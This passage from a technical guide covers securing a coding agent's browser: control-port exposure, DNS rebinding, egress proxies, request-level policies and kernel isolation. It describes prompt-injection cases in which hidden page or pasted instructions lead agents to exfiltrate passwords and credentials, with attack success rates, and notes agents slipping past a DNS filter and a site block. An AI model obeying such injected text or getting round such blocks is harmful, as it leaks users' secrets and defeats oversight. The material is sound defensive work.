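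### Web pages and DNS rebinding

A page in the developer's everyday browser can also send requests to ports on her laptop. The browser's same-origin policy normally prevents the page from reading replies from a different origin, meaning a different combination of protocol, host name and port. A hostile page can therefore send a request to localhost:9222, but it can't read the list of pages or the WebSocket addresses.

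DNS rebinding defeats this policy by changing the numeric address behind a host name. GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* describes an attack that works like this:

1. The developer's browser loads a page from the attacker's domain, on the same port number as the local service.
2. The attacker's DNS server, which tells browsers the domain's numeric address, switches its answer to 127.0.0.1.
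3. The page's script sends another request to the attacker's domain. The browser connects to the laptop itself but still considers it the same origin, so the script can read the reply.

Browsers resist DNS rebinding by caching DNS answers, and some also restrict requests from public sites to local addresses. GitHub calls the caching defense far from perfect and notes that the address 0.0.0.0 got past the newer restriction on Linux and macOS. Free tools automate the attack, although people often dismiss it as unreliable because it depends on so many caches.

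A server can recognize a rebinding attack from the Host header, which contains the name the browser used. In an attack, that name is still the attacker's domain, and the page's script can't change it. Chrome's control port therefore refuses HTTP requests unless the Host header contains `localhost` or a numeric address. As a side effect, a request to `shop-browser:9222` in the shop setup fails, so the agent has to look up the container's numeric address first.

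A page can also send a request straight to 127.0.0.1, without rebinding. The Host header is then correct, so the server has to check the Origin header, which identifies the site that sent the request. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an advisory for dynoxide, another local server, which explains that checking only the Host header leaves this gap. Checking only the Origin header isn't enough either, because browsers omit it from ordinary GET requests to what they consider the same origin, including a rebound domain.

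Chrome checks the Origin header when a page tries to open a WebSocket to the control port, and rejects origins that the user hasn't allowed. According to Browserless' *How to Use Chrome Remote Debugging and When to Go Further*, some local examples add `--remote-allow-origins=*` as a compatibility workaround. That setting allows every origin, so a container's command should not include it.

These checks work only against browsers, because other programs can send any Host header and omit the Origin header. A local service that can run commands also needs authentication. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* gives the example of MCP Inspector, a debugging tool for MCP servers. Before version 0.14.1 it had no authentication between its two parts, so a hostile page could connect to it on localhost and run code on the developer's machine.

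### Chrome's restriction on the everyday profile

Malware already running on a computer can use the control port too. Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, reports that Chrome's developers saw more attackers extract cookies this way after Chrome began encrypting cookies more strongly. Through the port, an attacker can get decrypted cookies from the browser without breaking the encryption.

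Since version 136, Chrome has ignored `--remote-debugging-port` and `--remote-debugging-pipe` for its default data directory, where people keep their everyday logins. To use either switch, a program must also specify another directory with `--user-data-dir`, which Chrome encrypts with a different key. Chrome for Testing, a separate build for automation, keeps the old behavior.

The change mainly protects the laptop, where a program can no longer restart the developer's usual Chrome with a debugging switch and collect her logins. It doesn't affect the shop's container, which already keeps its profile in `/tmp/profile`, and it adds no authentication to the port.

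Developers can easily give up that benefit. JetBrains' *Javascript Debugger* tells users who want their own settings while debugging to keep their Chrome data in a custom directory. The port then again exposes any account they sign in to there. SpecterOps' *Return of the Cookie Monster* (2026) describes ways to enable debugging without the launch switch, so the restriction makes cookie theft harder but doesn't end it. Where nobody needs remote debugging, an administrator can disable it with a policy, according to Chromium's source code.

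### Playwright MCP's published port

Microsoft's *Playwright MCP* is an MCP server that runs between the agent and the browser. The agent asks the server to click a button or open a page, and the server sends the commands to the browser. The server normally communicates with the agent through standard input and output, but it can also listen on a port, and then it matters who can connect to that port too.

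Versions before 0.0.40 were open to DNS rebinding. NVD's *CVE-2025-9611 Detail* (2026) says the server didn't validate the Origin header, so a hostile page could send requests to a server on the user's machine and trigger its tools. It rates the severity 7.2 out of 10. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-9611*, the patch checks the Host header instead and returns a 403 error if the hostname isn't on its list of allowed names. That stops rebinding, but by the reasoning in the dynoxide advisory, a request sent directly to 127.0.0.1 would pass the same check. Whether such a request could trigger a tool depends on what else the server requires.

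Microsoft still documents a Docker command that runs the server as a long-lived service with `-p 8931:8931`, `--host 0.0.0.0` and `--no-sandbox`. The `-p` option exposes the server to the office network because it names no address on the laptop. Writing `-p 127.0.0.1:8931:8931` instead keeps other machines out. The `--host 0.0.0.0` option only makes the server listen on the container's network interfaces, which publishing the port requires.

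The command sets up no authentication, and a client can do more through this server than over CDP. One of the server's standard tools, `browser_run_code_unsafe`, runs any JavaScript in the server's own process, so an intruder can run programs in the container as well as control the browser. Microsoft describes the tool as equivalent to remote code execution. The server's default list of allowed hosts doesn't block other machines, because it includes `localhost` and a program on another machine can put that name in its Host header.

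This command is hard to reconcile with the warnings in Microsoft's documentation. The README says Playwright MCP "is not a security boundary", and Playwright's *Networking and Security* tells users never to browse untrusted content with it. By that advice, the agent could use Playwright MCP to check the shop but not to read a stranger's CSS documentation.

Microsoft's other Docker command is safer because it publishes no port. The agent program starts the container with `docker run -i` and communicates with it through standard input and output, and Docker deletes the container when it exits. However, the browser's sandbox is probably off here too, because the image's Dockerfile, as reproduced by Mintlify, puts `--no-sandbox` in the default startup command. To turn the sandbox on, a developer has to replace that command and add the seccomp profile.

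### What each protection stops

Each of the usual protections keeps out different clients:

| Protection | Keeps out | Doesn't keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe instead of a port | Other containers, other machines and web pages | Code that takes over the program holding the pipe |
| Private Docker network | Containers on other networks | Containers on the same network and, on Linux, programs on the laptop |
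| Source-address allowlist | Other containers on the same network | Any program that connects from an allowed address |
| Token | Programs and pages that don't have it | Any program that can read it |
| Password on the remote viewer | Strangers who find the viewer | Anyone who can reach the control port |

A pipe is the best choice when the agent program runs on the laptop and can start the browser itself. It works less well in the two-container setup, because an agent inside a container would need Docker access to start the browser's container.

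OpenClaw uses a port and limits who can reach it. Chromium listens on 127.0.0.1 inside a container on a dedicated network, and the `cdpSourceRange` setting restricts which addresses may connect from outside the container. The guide's example, `172.21.0.1/32`, allows one address. On a Docker network, an address ending in .1 usually belongs to the host, so this setting would admit OpenClaw's main program and refuse a neighboring container. It would also admit any other program on the host. If the developer also publishes the port, connections from elsewhere may appear to come from the same address, because Docker sometimes relays them through the host.

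A token can distinguish two programs at the same address. Cloudflare, which rents out browsers, requires customers to create a token before they connect, according to its *Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP)*. Playwright's *Configuration* lists a `--cdp-header` option that can send a token with the connection request. Chromium doesn't check tokens, so the developer needs to put a proxy in front of it that does. Chromium must also listen only on loopback so that clients can't bypass the proxy. In the shop task, the token would also have to be stored where the layout package can't read it, which is difficult if the package runs under the same account as the agent.

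For a browser on another machine, *Headless Chromium & the Chrome DevTools Protocol* recommends keeping the port on 127.0.0.1 and connecting through an SSH tunnel, so that only people with an SSH login can reach the port.

A remote viewer lets someone control the browser without using CDP. noVNC, for example, shows the container's screen in a web page and passes on mouse clicks and typing. Someone who reaches the viewer can read whatever is on the screen and use any account the browser is logged in to.

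OpenClaw protects its viewer with a password by default and gives the user a link with a short-lived token. The link opens a local page, which passes the password to noVNC in the URL fragment, the part of a web address after the `#`. Browsers don't send that part to the server, so the password stays out of the server's logs. An agent that only needs screenshots doesn't need a viewer.

### An agent that obeys the wrong instructions

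These protections don't help if a paragraph on the documentation page misleads the agent itself, because the agent connects from the right address with the right token. A command to read a cookie looks the same whether the developer or an attacker wanted it.

Giving the agent fewer commands can help a little. By default, Playwright MCP blocks `file://` addresses and leaves the cookie tools off until the user enables them. But its standard tool for running arbitrary code can get around those limits, and Microsoft describes the file restriction as a convenience that is easy to bypass deliberately. If the agent also has a shell that can reach port 9222, it can skip the MCP server and send CDP commands directly.

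The developer has more control over which browser the agent can reach and what that browser holds. OpenClaw's `allowHostControl` setting is off by default, which stops a sandboxed session from choosing the laptop's browser over the container's. If the container's browser is logged in only to a test account on the shop, a misled agent can hand over that account's cookie but not the developer's email.

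## Hostile pages, network access and logins

The container, Chromium's sandbox and the protections on the control port can all work perfectly, and the developer can still lose her database password. Suppose the agent opened the shop's settings file earlier in the session to find out why a page wouldn't load. The password is now part of the model's input. The agent then reads the CSS documentation page, where a hidden paragraph claims that the complete reference is at another address and that readers must add their project's database password to the end of it. If the model obeys, the theft takes three steps:

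1. The agent program tells the browser to open the attacker's address, which now ends with the password.
2. The browser looks up the host name and connects.
3. The browser requests the page, and the attacker's server records the full address.

A browser does the same for every link it opens. No step exploits a flaw, so Chromium's sandbox has nothing to block. Docker's seccomp filter has to allow `connect`, or the browser couldn't load any page. The developer can only make the model less likely to follow a hostile page's instructions, and limit what it can send and where.

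### How often the attacks succeed

Published success rates for prompt injection range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, its safeguards and how much freedom the testers gave the attacker.

When Anthropic announced a pilot of its Chrome extension in August 2025, it reported that prompt-injection attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with its first safeguards. In November, it tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. For the Claude Opus 5 system card in July 2026, it used attacks by professional red-teamers. It ran some of these tests with auto mode, in which probes look for injected instructions in what the model reads and a classifier blocks dangerous actions.

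In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections, most of them from live websites, and tried them on agents in a test environment with made-up private data. After each failed attack, one model studied the agent's run to find out why, and another rewrote the injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 attacking agents that shared notes and their best attempts. The target agents called tools, for example to book a tutor, but didn't browse the web.

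| Test | Model | Attempts | Safeguards outside the model | Attacker's freedom | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 per environment | None | Combines known techniques | 8.0% of those the model encountered |
| Same | Same | Same | Improved page classifiers | Same | 1.4% of those the model encountered |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 10 per scenario | None | Tailors attacks to the test scenarios | 11 of 129 scenarios |
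| Same | Same | Same | Auto mode | Same | 0 of 129 scenarios |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | Up to 64 per task | None | Rewrites the attack after studying each failure | 30.66% of tasks |
| Same | GPT-5.5 | Same | None | Same | 65.23% of tasks |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 320 per scenario | None | Coordinates 16 agents | 34% of scenarios |

The tests in these rows differ too much to be used to rank the models. Sonnet 5 was also in Anthropic's July test, where attackers succeeded in 9 of 129 scenarios (7%) when no safeguards were in place. A more persistent attacker that learned from its failures succeeded against the same model on nearly a third of tasks. Before rewriting, the injections that Chen and colleagues collected succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against any model. After rewriting, they succeeded on 79 to 95% of tasks against the five models not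 in the table.

Prompt injection is much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. VentureBeat reports a similar rise for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the rate for 200 attempts to 57.1%.

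Human attackers succeeded less often per attempt in a public competition with 464 participants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Participants could see the agent's full conversation, but an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and met the rules about concealing it.

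In practice, an attacker using a documentation page may get only one attempt at a developer's agent. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't know the target's setup and risk detection if they try repeatedly. However, an attacker can test the page against the same model before publishing it, so the one attempt may use a version that has already worked.

More capable models are also more effective attackers. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to attack Gemini 4 Argon, no attack succeeded within 150 queries. When they used Argon to attack itself, attacks succeeded in 13% of scenarios within the same limit. The attackers' goals were mostly harmless, such as logging someone's blood pressure, so a model that failed this test might still refuse to send out a password.

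No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios with auto mode, which is encouraging, but the true success rate for similar scenarios could still be about 2%. Earlier results also may not hold against new attacks. In Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, 16.7% of the newer attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, compared with the 1.4% reported at the time. The thinking settings and the grading had also changed, so the newer attacks may not explain the whole difference.

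A separate detector can screen pages before the agent reads them, but it raises false alarms. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose model at detecting injections, and it still flagged about one clean page in seven. A small detector trained for the purpose flagged between 1.35% and 7.40% of clean pages, depending on the page's format. A model may also follow an injection that it can recognize. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that injection when asked to look for one.

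### Limiting where the browser can connect

If the browser can't reach the attacker's server, the agent can't use it to send the password there, even if the model follows the page's instructions. Egress controls range from removing network access entirely to checking each request the browser sends.

With **no network** (`--network=none`), the container has only its own localhost. The agent can send the browser commands through a pipe and have it render an HTML file stored in the container, but the browser can't open the shop or the documentation page. The agent's shell may still have network access, though, and anything the agent reads in the browser can leave through the shell.

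Docker's `--internal` option creates a network whose containers can reach one another but not the internet. If `shop-net` is such a network, the browser can still open the shop and the agent can still reach the browser's port 9222. The agent's container needs a second network to contact the model provider, so code running in that container can still send data from the browser to the internet.

**A filtering proxy.** To let the browser read the web, the developer can add a proxy that belongs to both `shop-net` and an outside network, and send Chromium's requests to it with the `--proxy-server` flag. For an encrypted page, the browser asks the proxy to connect to a named host. If the name is on the allowlist, the proxy relays the encrypted data without reading it. `shop-net` must stay isolated so that the proxy is the only route out, because Chromium bypasses its proxy for some local addresses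 and a compromised browser can ignore the flag.

An allowlist doesn't control what happens on an allowed host. If the list includes GitHub, a misled agent with an account there can post the password in a comment on the attacker's project.

Allowlists suit package downloads because a project usually gets its packages from one or two registries that the developer knows in advance, and installing packages requires only downloads. A registry that accepts uploads could still receive stolen data, so a read-only copy is safer.

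Open browsing is much less predictable. The answer to a CSS question may be on a site that nobody thought to list, and many useful sites let anyone publish. Asking the developer to approve each new host doesn't solve this. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each as the number grew.

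**Inspection of requests.** A proxy can decrypt traffic if the developer makes the browser trust the proxy's own certificates. It can then check the full address and contents of each request and could refuse any that contain the database password. But a simple text search won't find the password if the agent has encoded it, and blocking uploads doesn't help if the password is in the address of an ordinary page request. The proxy also handles every login in readable form, so an attacker who takes it over gets them all. Inspection works best with narrow rules, such as permitting only three kinds of request to one host.

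Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says users of its command sandbox can substitute their own proxy to enforce such rules on outgoing traffic.

### Private addresses, redirects and name lookups

A browser on an ordinary Docker network can usually reach both the public web and other machines on the laptop's local network. In an office, these may include the router's settings page, an internal wiki and a colleague's test server. They use private addresses, such as those beginning with 10 or 192.168, and some give access to anyone who can connect.

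On a rented cloud server, the address 169.254.169.254 usually leads to a metadata service, which gives programs information about the server and sometimes temporary credentials for the customer's cloud account. Cloud providers have added protections, such as requiring a header that an ordinary page visit doesn't send, but blocking the address is simpler, since an agent's browser has no reason to contact the service. Chromium bypasses its proxy for some local addresses, including this one, so the block has to be at the network level.

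The proxy should refuse private addresses, and it has to check the numeric address because anyone can point a public domain name at 192.168.1.1. It should look up the name once, check the result and connect to that address. If it looks up the name again before connecting, an attacker can change the answer in between, as in the DNS rebinding attack on the control port.

Redirects require the same check. An approved page can redirect the browser to any other address, and the browser follows automatically. A filter in the agent program misses the redirect if it checks only the address the agent requested. The proxy checks the new destination because the browser has to request another connection through it.

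A DNS lookup can leak a little data, because whoever runs a domain's name server can see the requested names. A browser behind a proxy doesn't need to look up outside names, since the proxy does it. The proxy should check its allowlist before looking up any name. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that one of its agents had got past a filter on DNS lookups.

### The route to localhost:3000

Many developers run the development server directly on the laptop and give the browser's container a route there, for example with `--add-host=hostmachine:host-gateway`.

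The browser can also use that route to reach laptop ports other than 3000. On Linux, it can try to connect to any service that listens on all of the laptop's addresses, which may include the shop's database or another project's server. It could do so even without the option, which only gives the laptop a name. In Docker Desktop, or on Linux with `--network=host`, the browser can also reach services that listen only on localhost. Many local services have no password because their developers assumed that only programs on the same machine would connect.

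A relay can restrict the browser to the one port it needs:

```
docker network create --internal \
  --opt com.docker.network.bridge.gateway_mode_ipv4=isolated \
  shop-net
docker run --detach --rm --name shop \
  --add-host=laptop:host-gateway \
  alpine/socat:VERSION TCP-LISTEN:3000,fork TCP:laptop:3000
docker network connect shop-net shop
```

The first command creates the isolated network. Its `--opt` setting, which requires a recent version of Docker, also keeps the laptop from having an address on it. The second command starts socat, a relay that forwards every connection on its port 3000 to port 3000 on the laptop. The third connects the relay to `shop-net`, where the browser can use `http://shop:3000` to reach port 3000 on the laptop but can't reach any other port there.

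On Linux, the development server has to listen on the laptop's address on Docker's default network, usually 172.17.0.1. Listening on all addresses would also work but could expose the unfinished shop to the office network. Some development servers reject the host name `shop` until the developer adds it to their settings. The launcher has to test the control port from the agent's container, because the laptop can no longer reach that port directly.

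The relay doesn't limit what the browser can do in the shop, so a misled agent can still change real orders if the shop uses the live database.

### Data that left through permitted paths

In May 2026, Anthropic described two cases in which data left through a path that its own rules allowed. In one, a controlled exercise that February, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

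The instructions came from the user in this case, so safeguards that compare the agent's actions with the user's request detected nothing unusual. The shop's developer would face the same problem if she pasted in a setup prompt from a forum. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing request.

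An outside party reported the other case, which involved Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude read other files in the workspace and used that key to upload them through Anthropic's file service to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs to work.

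Anthropic added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that intercepts traffic to its API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine. The proxy therefore rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data on the agent's behalf. Anthropic's servers couldn't have checked the token themselves, because they can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

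Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that it permits everything a program can do on that host. The developer should therefore check whether a stranger could receive data at each allowed host. Anthropic also notes that its virtual machine and system call filters held, while the proxy it wrote itself failed. A developer who needs a filter is therefore probably better off configuring an established proxy than writing a new one.

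### What the browser is logged in to

A fresh profile is the safest choice because it contains no logins. It is enough for reading public documentation and for checking the "Buy" button. But if the agent types a password during the task, the model's input and the browser's profile may both then contain secrets.

For pages that require a sign-in, the developer can create a test account with only the permissions the task needs. The account should have its own password and belong to a copy of the shop with invented customers. If a hostile page tricks the agent into revealing the login, the developer can delete the account. An administrator account on the live shop doesn't count as a test account, even if nobody else uses it.

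A proxy outside the sandbox can also add the credential. Anthropic does this for Git when Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with the proxy. The proxy checks the request, for instance that the agent is pushing only to the permitted branch, then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

Keeping a login out of the agent's container is harder with a browser. A proxy that inspects requests could add the login to requests for the shop's test site, but websites often respond to a login by setting a new cookie. Unless the proxy removes that cookie, the browser then holds a working login. Even if it does, a misled agent can still use the account for as long as the proxy adds the login.

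Using the developer's own session is the riskiest option. Claude in Chrome works with the user's existing logins, which is convenient for internal tools that have no other connection to the agent. OpenAI's built-in browser also supports sign-in. In either case, an attacker whose injection succeeds can act as the developer on any site where she is logged in, and could also copy her cookies through the control port. Anthropic reports that with probes and the action classifier, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against Opus 5. Companies can limit Claude in Chrome to approved domains. For the shop task, the developer gains almost nothing from using her own session, because a test account can show the same pages.

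### CELLMATE's rules for individual requests

A host allowlist can't let an agent comment on GitLab while preventing it from adding an SSH key there. Rules about clicks can't do this reliably either, because the same click can have different effects on different pages. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent blocked from opening Hacker News directly found it through a search engine and clicked the result.

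Their system, a Chrome extension, checks the browser's HTTP requests instead. Whichever button the agent clicks, adding an SSH key on GitLab sends a POST request to a particular address. CELLMATE decides whether to allow such a request as follows:

1. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which lists the site's requests and gives each a plain meaning, such as "place order".
2. The developers or another trusted party write policies that allow, deny or set conditions on those actions, such as a maximum price.
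3. A language model reads the user's task and chooses the fewest policies that it needs. It doesn't see any web pages, so a hostile page can't influence the choice.
4. The user confirms the policies, and the extension blocks requests that they don't permit.

Conditions can also depend on earlier requests. A $50 limit on each order wouldn't stop an agent from placing two $49 orders, so CELLMATE can also count requests and allow only one.

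Meng and colleagues tested how well three models chose policies for 209 shopping, travel and coding tasks. All three chose correctly at least 94% of the time in each category. They were less accurate when they also had to fill in values such as a price limit. The lowest accuracy was 81%, on 32 shopping tasks.

To test enforcement, the researchers assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that tried to steal access tokens, delete projects or add an attacker's SSH key on GitLab, while the policies permitted only reading and writing issues. CELLMATE blocked all 12. In a separate test, a series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without the extension. The extension added 7.25% to that time with 100 sitemap entries and 15% with 300. Both delays are small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

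All 12 attacks required actions that the policies forbade, so the result shows that the blocking works but not how often it would stop a real theft. An agent allowed to comment on issues can put the database password in a comment, because CELLMATE doesn't check the content of permitted comments. It also doesn't check messages sent over WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates. Sitemaps must be updated whenever a site changes, and the researchers wrote theirs for GitLab by hand.

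CELLMATE fits a coding agent's browser poorly for two further reasons. It assumes that the agent can't use developer tools or change browser settings, but an agent with access to the control port can do both. The developer would so have to put the checks in a proxy outside the browser, where some of the page information that CELLMATE uses, such as a displayed total, is harder to get. CELLMATE also grants nothing if the task doesn't name a website, as in a request to fix a button and look up any unclear CSS rules.

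### One browser for the shop, another for the web

The shop task combines testing the shop with doing research, and the two jobs don't need the same access. A browser that may open only the shop can't look up a CSS rule, and the developer can't list every site that might explain one. This is a good reason not to put the same strict rules on all of an agent's browsing.

The developer can therefore run two browser containers. The testing browser is on the isolated network, can reach only the shop, through the relay, and may be logged in to a test account. The reading browser has a fresh profile and can open any public site, but it has no route to the shop, the laptop or private addresses. If an attacker takes over the reading browser through the documentation page, they find no logins there and cannot reach the unfinished shop.

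The second container uses more memory and needs another set of options in the launcher. Some pages need outside services, such as a payment form or a font server, and the developer has to allow those hosts in the testing browser. The list of allowed hosts should be short and rarely change, because it depends on the shop's own code. She doesn't need the second container if a plain download tool such as WebFetch can read the documentation.

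Splitting the browsers doesn't prevent the theft described at the start of this section, because the agent uses both. It can read the password in the settings file and put it in a URL that it opens in the reading browser. To prevent this, the developer has to keep the password away from whichever model reads the web. She can have the documentation read by a separate agent that has no access to the project or the earlier conversation and returns only the CSS rule in a fixed format. Anthropic describes this use of sub-agents but warns that it creates a new route for injection if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's answer more than the page it came from.

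## Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

The shop's testing browser, its reading browser and the agent's shell now run in separate containers, but they all send their system calls to the same kernel. If an attacker takes over the reading browser through the documentation page and then exploits a flaw in the shared kernel, they can still reach the source code and the test account. The developer can prevent this by running the browser on a different kernel from the host's. That kernel can be an ordinary program, as in gVisor, or part of a microVM.

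### Which kernel handles the browser's calls

In a plain container, the browser's system calls go to the host's kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the code that handles them can gain control of the whole host.

gVisor replaces most of that code for the programs it runs. It is a user-space kernel, which means that it does a kernel's work but runs as an ordinary process. When a renderer makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and usually works out the answer from its own records of processes, files and connections. It calls the host's kernel only for what it can't do alone, and a seccomp filter limits those calls. An attacker who takes over gVisor therefore controls a tightly restricted process and usually needs another flaw, in the host's kernel, to go further.

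A microVM runs its own complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. The processor's virtualization hardware confines the guest to its own memory. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), gives the guest virtual devices such as a disk and a network card. To reach the host, an attacker needs a flaw in the VMM or in the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtualization hardware. The attacker must usually take control of the guest kernel first, because ordinary programs in the guest can't operate the virtual devices directly.

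The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* points out that attackers have escaped from containers through kernel flaws, and calls hardware virtualization a materially stronger boundary.

The table shows what an attacker who already controls a renderer still needs in order to reach the host.

| Where the browser runs | Kernel that handles its calls | With Chromium's sandbox on | With Chromium's sandbox off |
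|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container | The host's | A host kernel flaw that the renderer's filter leaves exposed, or a sandbox escape plus a flaw in the host kernel or Docker | A flaw in the host kernel or Docker |
| gVisor | gVisor's, which makes a limited set of calls to the host's | Usually a sandbox escape, a flaw in gVisor and a flaw in the host kernel | A flaw in gVisor and usually one in the host kernel |
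| MicroVM | The guest's | Usually a sandbox escape, a guest kernel flaw and a flaw in the VMM or hypervisor | Usually a guest kernel flaw and a flaw in the VMM or hypervisor |

When Chromium's sandbox is off, an attacker can steal the browser's logins without using any of the flaws in the last column, because the renderer can read the browser's profile whichever kernel handles its system calls. A microVM therefore doesn't replace Chromium's sandbox.

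The table mentions Docker because an attacker can also escape through the software that manages containers. In November 2025, Docker fixed three flaws in runc, the program that sets up and starts containers, each of which allowed a full escape. In May 2026, it fixed a flaw in `docker cp` that let a malicious container run programs as root on the host, according to its release notes. The launcher for the shop's browser doesn't use `docker cp`, so this flaw wouldn't have affected it.

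### Copy Fail

CVE-2026-31431, known as Copy Fail, illustrates the risk of sharing a kernel. The flaw was in AF_ALG, the Linux socket interface that lets programs use the kernel's cryptographic functions. Docker (2026) says it affected every unpatched kernel shipped since 2017, and that an attacker needed only the ability to create an AF_ALG socket. Docker's default settings allowed containers to create these sockets.

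When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps a copy in memory, in the page cache, and gives that copy to other programs that read the same file. Copy Fail let an ordinary user write to the cached copy without permission to change the file. An attacker who could read a file could therefore temporarily change what every process on the host saw in it.

Docker stores an image layer once and shares it among all the containers that use it, so containers often read the same files. If the images for the reading browser and the agent shared a base layer, an attacker in the browser's container could have altered a system library from that layer, and the agent's container would have loaded the altered version. Separate Docker networks would not have prevented this, because the change doesn't travel over a network.

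The host was also at risk. Talos Linux is a system for running clusters of containers. According to Miggo's copy of a Talos advisory, an attacker who could start one ordinary container could become root on the machine by altering a program that the host or a more privileged container would later run.

Most options in the shop's `docker run` command would not have stopped the write. `--cap-drop=ALL` and `--user nobody` remove privileges the attack didn't need. `--read-only` blocks writes through the filesystem, which Copy Fail bypassed. `no-new-privileges` would have stopped the attacker from becoming root inside the container by altering a setuid program, but it would not have protected the other containers. Deleting the browser's container might not have undone the damage either, because the altered copy was in the host's memory, not in the container's writable layer.

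Chromium's sandbox, however, would probably have kept a compromised renderer from exploiting the flaw. Renderers don't need AF_ALG sockets, so there is no reason for their seccomp filter to allow them. This isn't certain, because the same filter once allowed MSG_OOB, another feature Chrome never used. A developer can check a particular version by finding the rule for `socket` in `baseline_policy.cc` in Chromium's source code. With `--no-sandbox`, only Docker's filter would have applied, and it allowed AF_ALG sockets until May 2026.

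The agent's container was more exposed than the browser's because an install script in a malicious package could have used Copy Fail without first exploiting a browser flaw.

Patching in time was also difficult. According to InfoQ (2026), the security firm Theori reported the flaw on March 23, and kernel developers added the fix to the main version of Linux on April 1. The flaw became public on April 29, when most distributions still had no fixed kernel. In a post dated May 27, Docker still listed Ubuntu as unpatched. A developer who installed every Ubuntu update the day it appeared could therefore have been vulnerable for about four weeks after the disclosure. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists the flaw as actively exploited.

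### Docker's two attempts at a repair

Docker couldn't fix the kernel, so it kept containers from reaching the faulty code. Version 29.4.2, released on May 1, added the default seccomp rule that makes `socket` refuse AF_ALG but allow ordinary network connections.

However, Linux also has an older system call, `socketcall`, that handles several network operations, including creating sockets. The program stores the arguments, such as the kind of socket, in an array in its memory and passes the kernel a pointer to it. A seccomp filter can't read that array, just as it can't read the options of `clone3`, so Docker could only allow or block `socketcall` entirely.

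It chose to block the call, assuming that only very old programs still used it. Since Linux 4.3, 32-bit programs had been able to create sockets directly, but older versions of the standard C library still used `socketcall` for all their 32-bit networking, as did every 32-bit Go program. The update cut off network access for many of these programs, including SteamCMD, which installs game servers, and some Windows programs running on Linux through Wine.

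Docker offered affected users a profile that allowed `socketcall` again, but warned that containers using it could still exploit Copy Fail. Removing all 32-bit programs from an image wouldn't have prevented this, because a 64-bit program can also make 32-bit system calls.

Version 29.4.3, released on May 6, moved the main defense to Linux security modules. These run their check just before the kernel creates the socket, when it has already read the arguments, so the check works whichever system call the program used. Docker added `deny network alg` to its AppArmor profile and a similar rule for SELinux, and allowed `socketcall` again. It kept the seccomp rule for `socket` as an extra layer. Docker's seccomp documentation still listed `socketcall` as blocked after this change, so the release notes are more reliable.

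The rule applies by default on hosts with AppArmor, such as most Ubuntu and Debian machines. On hosts with SELinux, it applies only if an administrator turns on Docker's SELinux support, which is off by default. On hosts with neither module, Docker leaves the path through `socketcall` open, and only a patched kernel closes it.

The shop therefore has to keep more than its custom seccomp profile up to date. `chromium.json` replaces Docker's seccomp filter but leaves its AppArmor profile in place. On an Ubuntu laptop with a current version of Docker, AppArmor would block AF_ALG even if the developer had copied the seccomp profile a year earlier. On a host without either module, that old copy would allow the attack if the kernel was unpatched.

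The same gap existed for AF_VSOCK, a kind of socket that connects a virtual machine to its host. Docker's filter already blocked AF_VSOCK sockets created through `socket`, but a container could still create one through `socketcall` until version 29.8.0 added module rules in September 2026. In November, Docker also blocked obsolete kinds of sockets in both default profiles.

Rules like these protect only the code they cover. A week after Copy Fail became public, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, which combines two flaws of the same general type. One is in the kernel's code for encrypted network traffic, which a rule about AF_ALG doesn't cover. According to LWN's *Dirty Frag*, Kim had planned to disclose the flaws on May 12 but published early, before any patches existed, because the embargo had been broken.

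A separate kernel limits the damage from such flaws even if nobody predicted them. A day after the disclosure, Srnka (2026) wrote in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* that his company's microVMs were unaffected by design. His company sells them, but the principle is sound. Each microVM has its own page cache, so an attacker who used the flaw inside one could not have altered the cached files used by the host or another microVM. They could still have altered files inside that microVM if its guest kernel was unpatched. gVisor would probably have helped too, because a program's request for a socket goes first to gVisor rather than to the host's faulty code.

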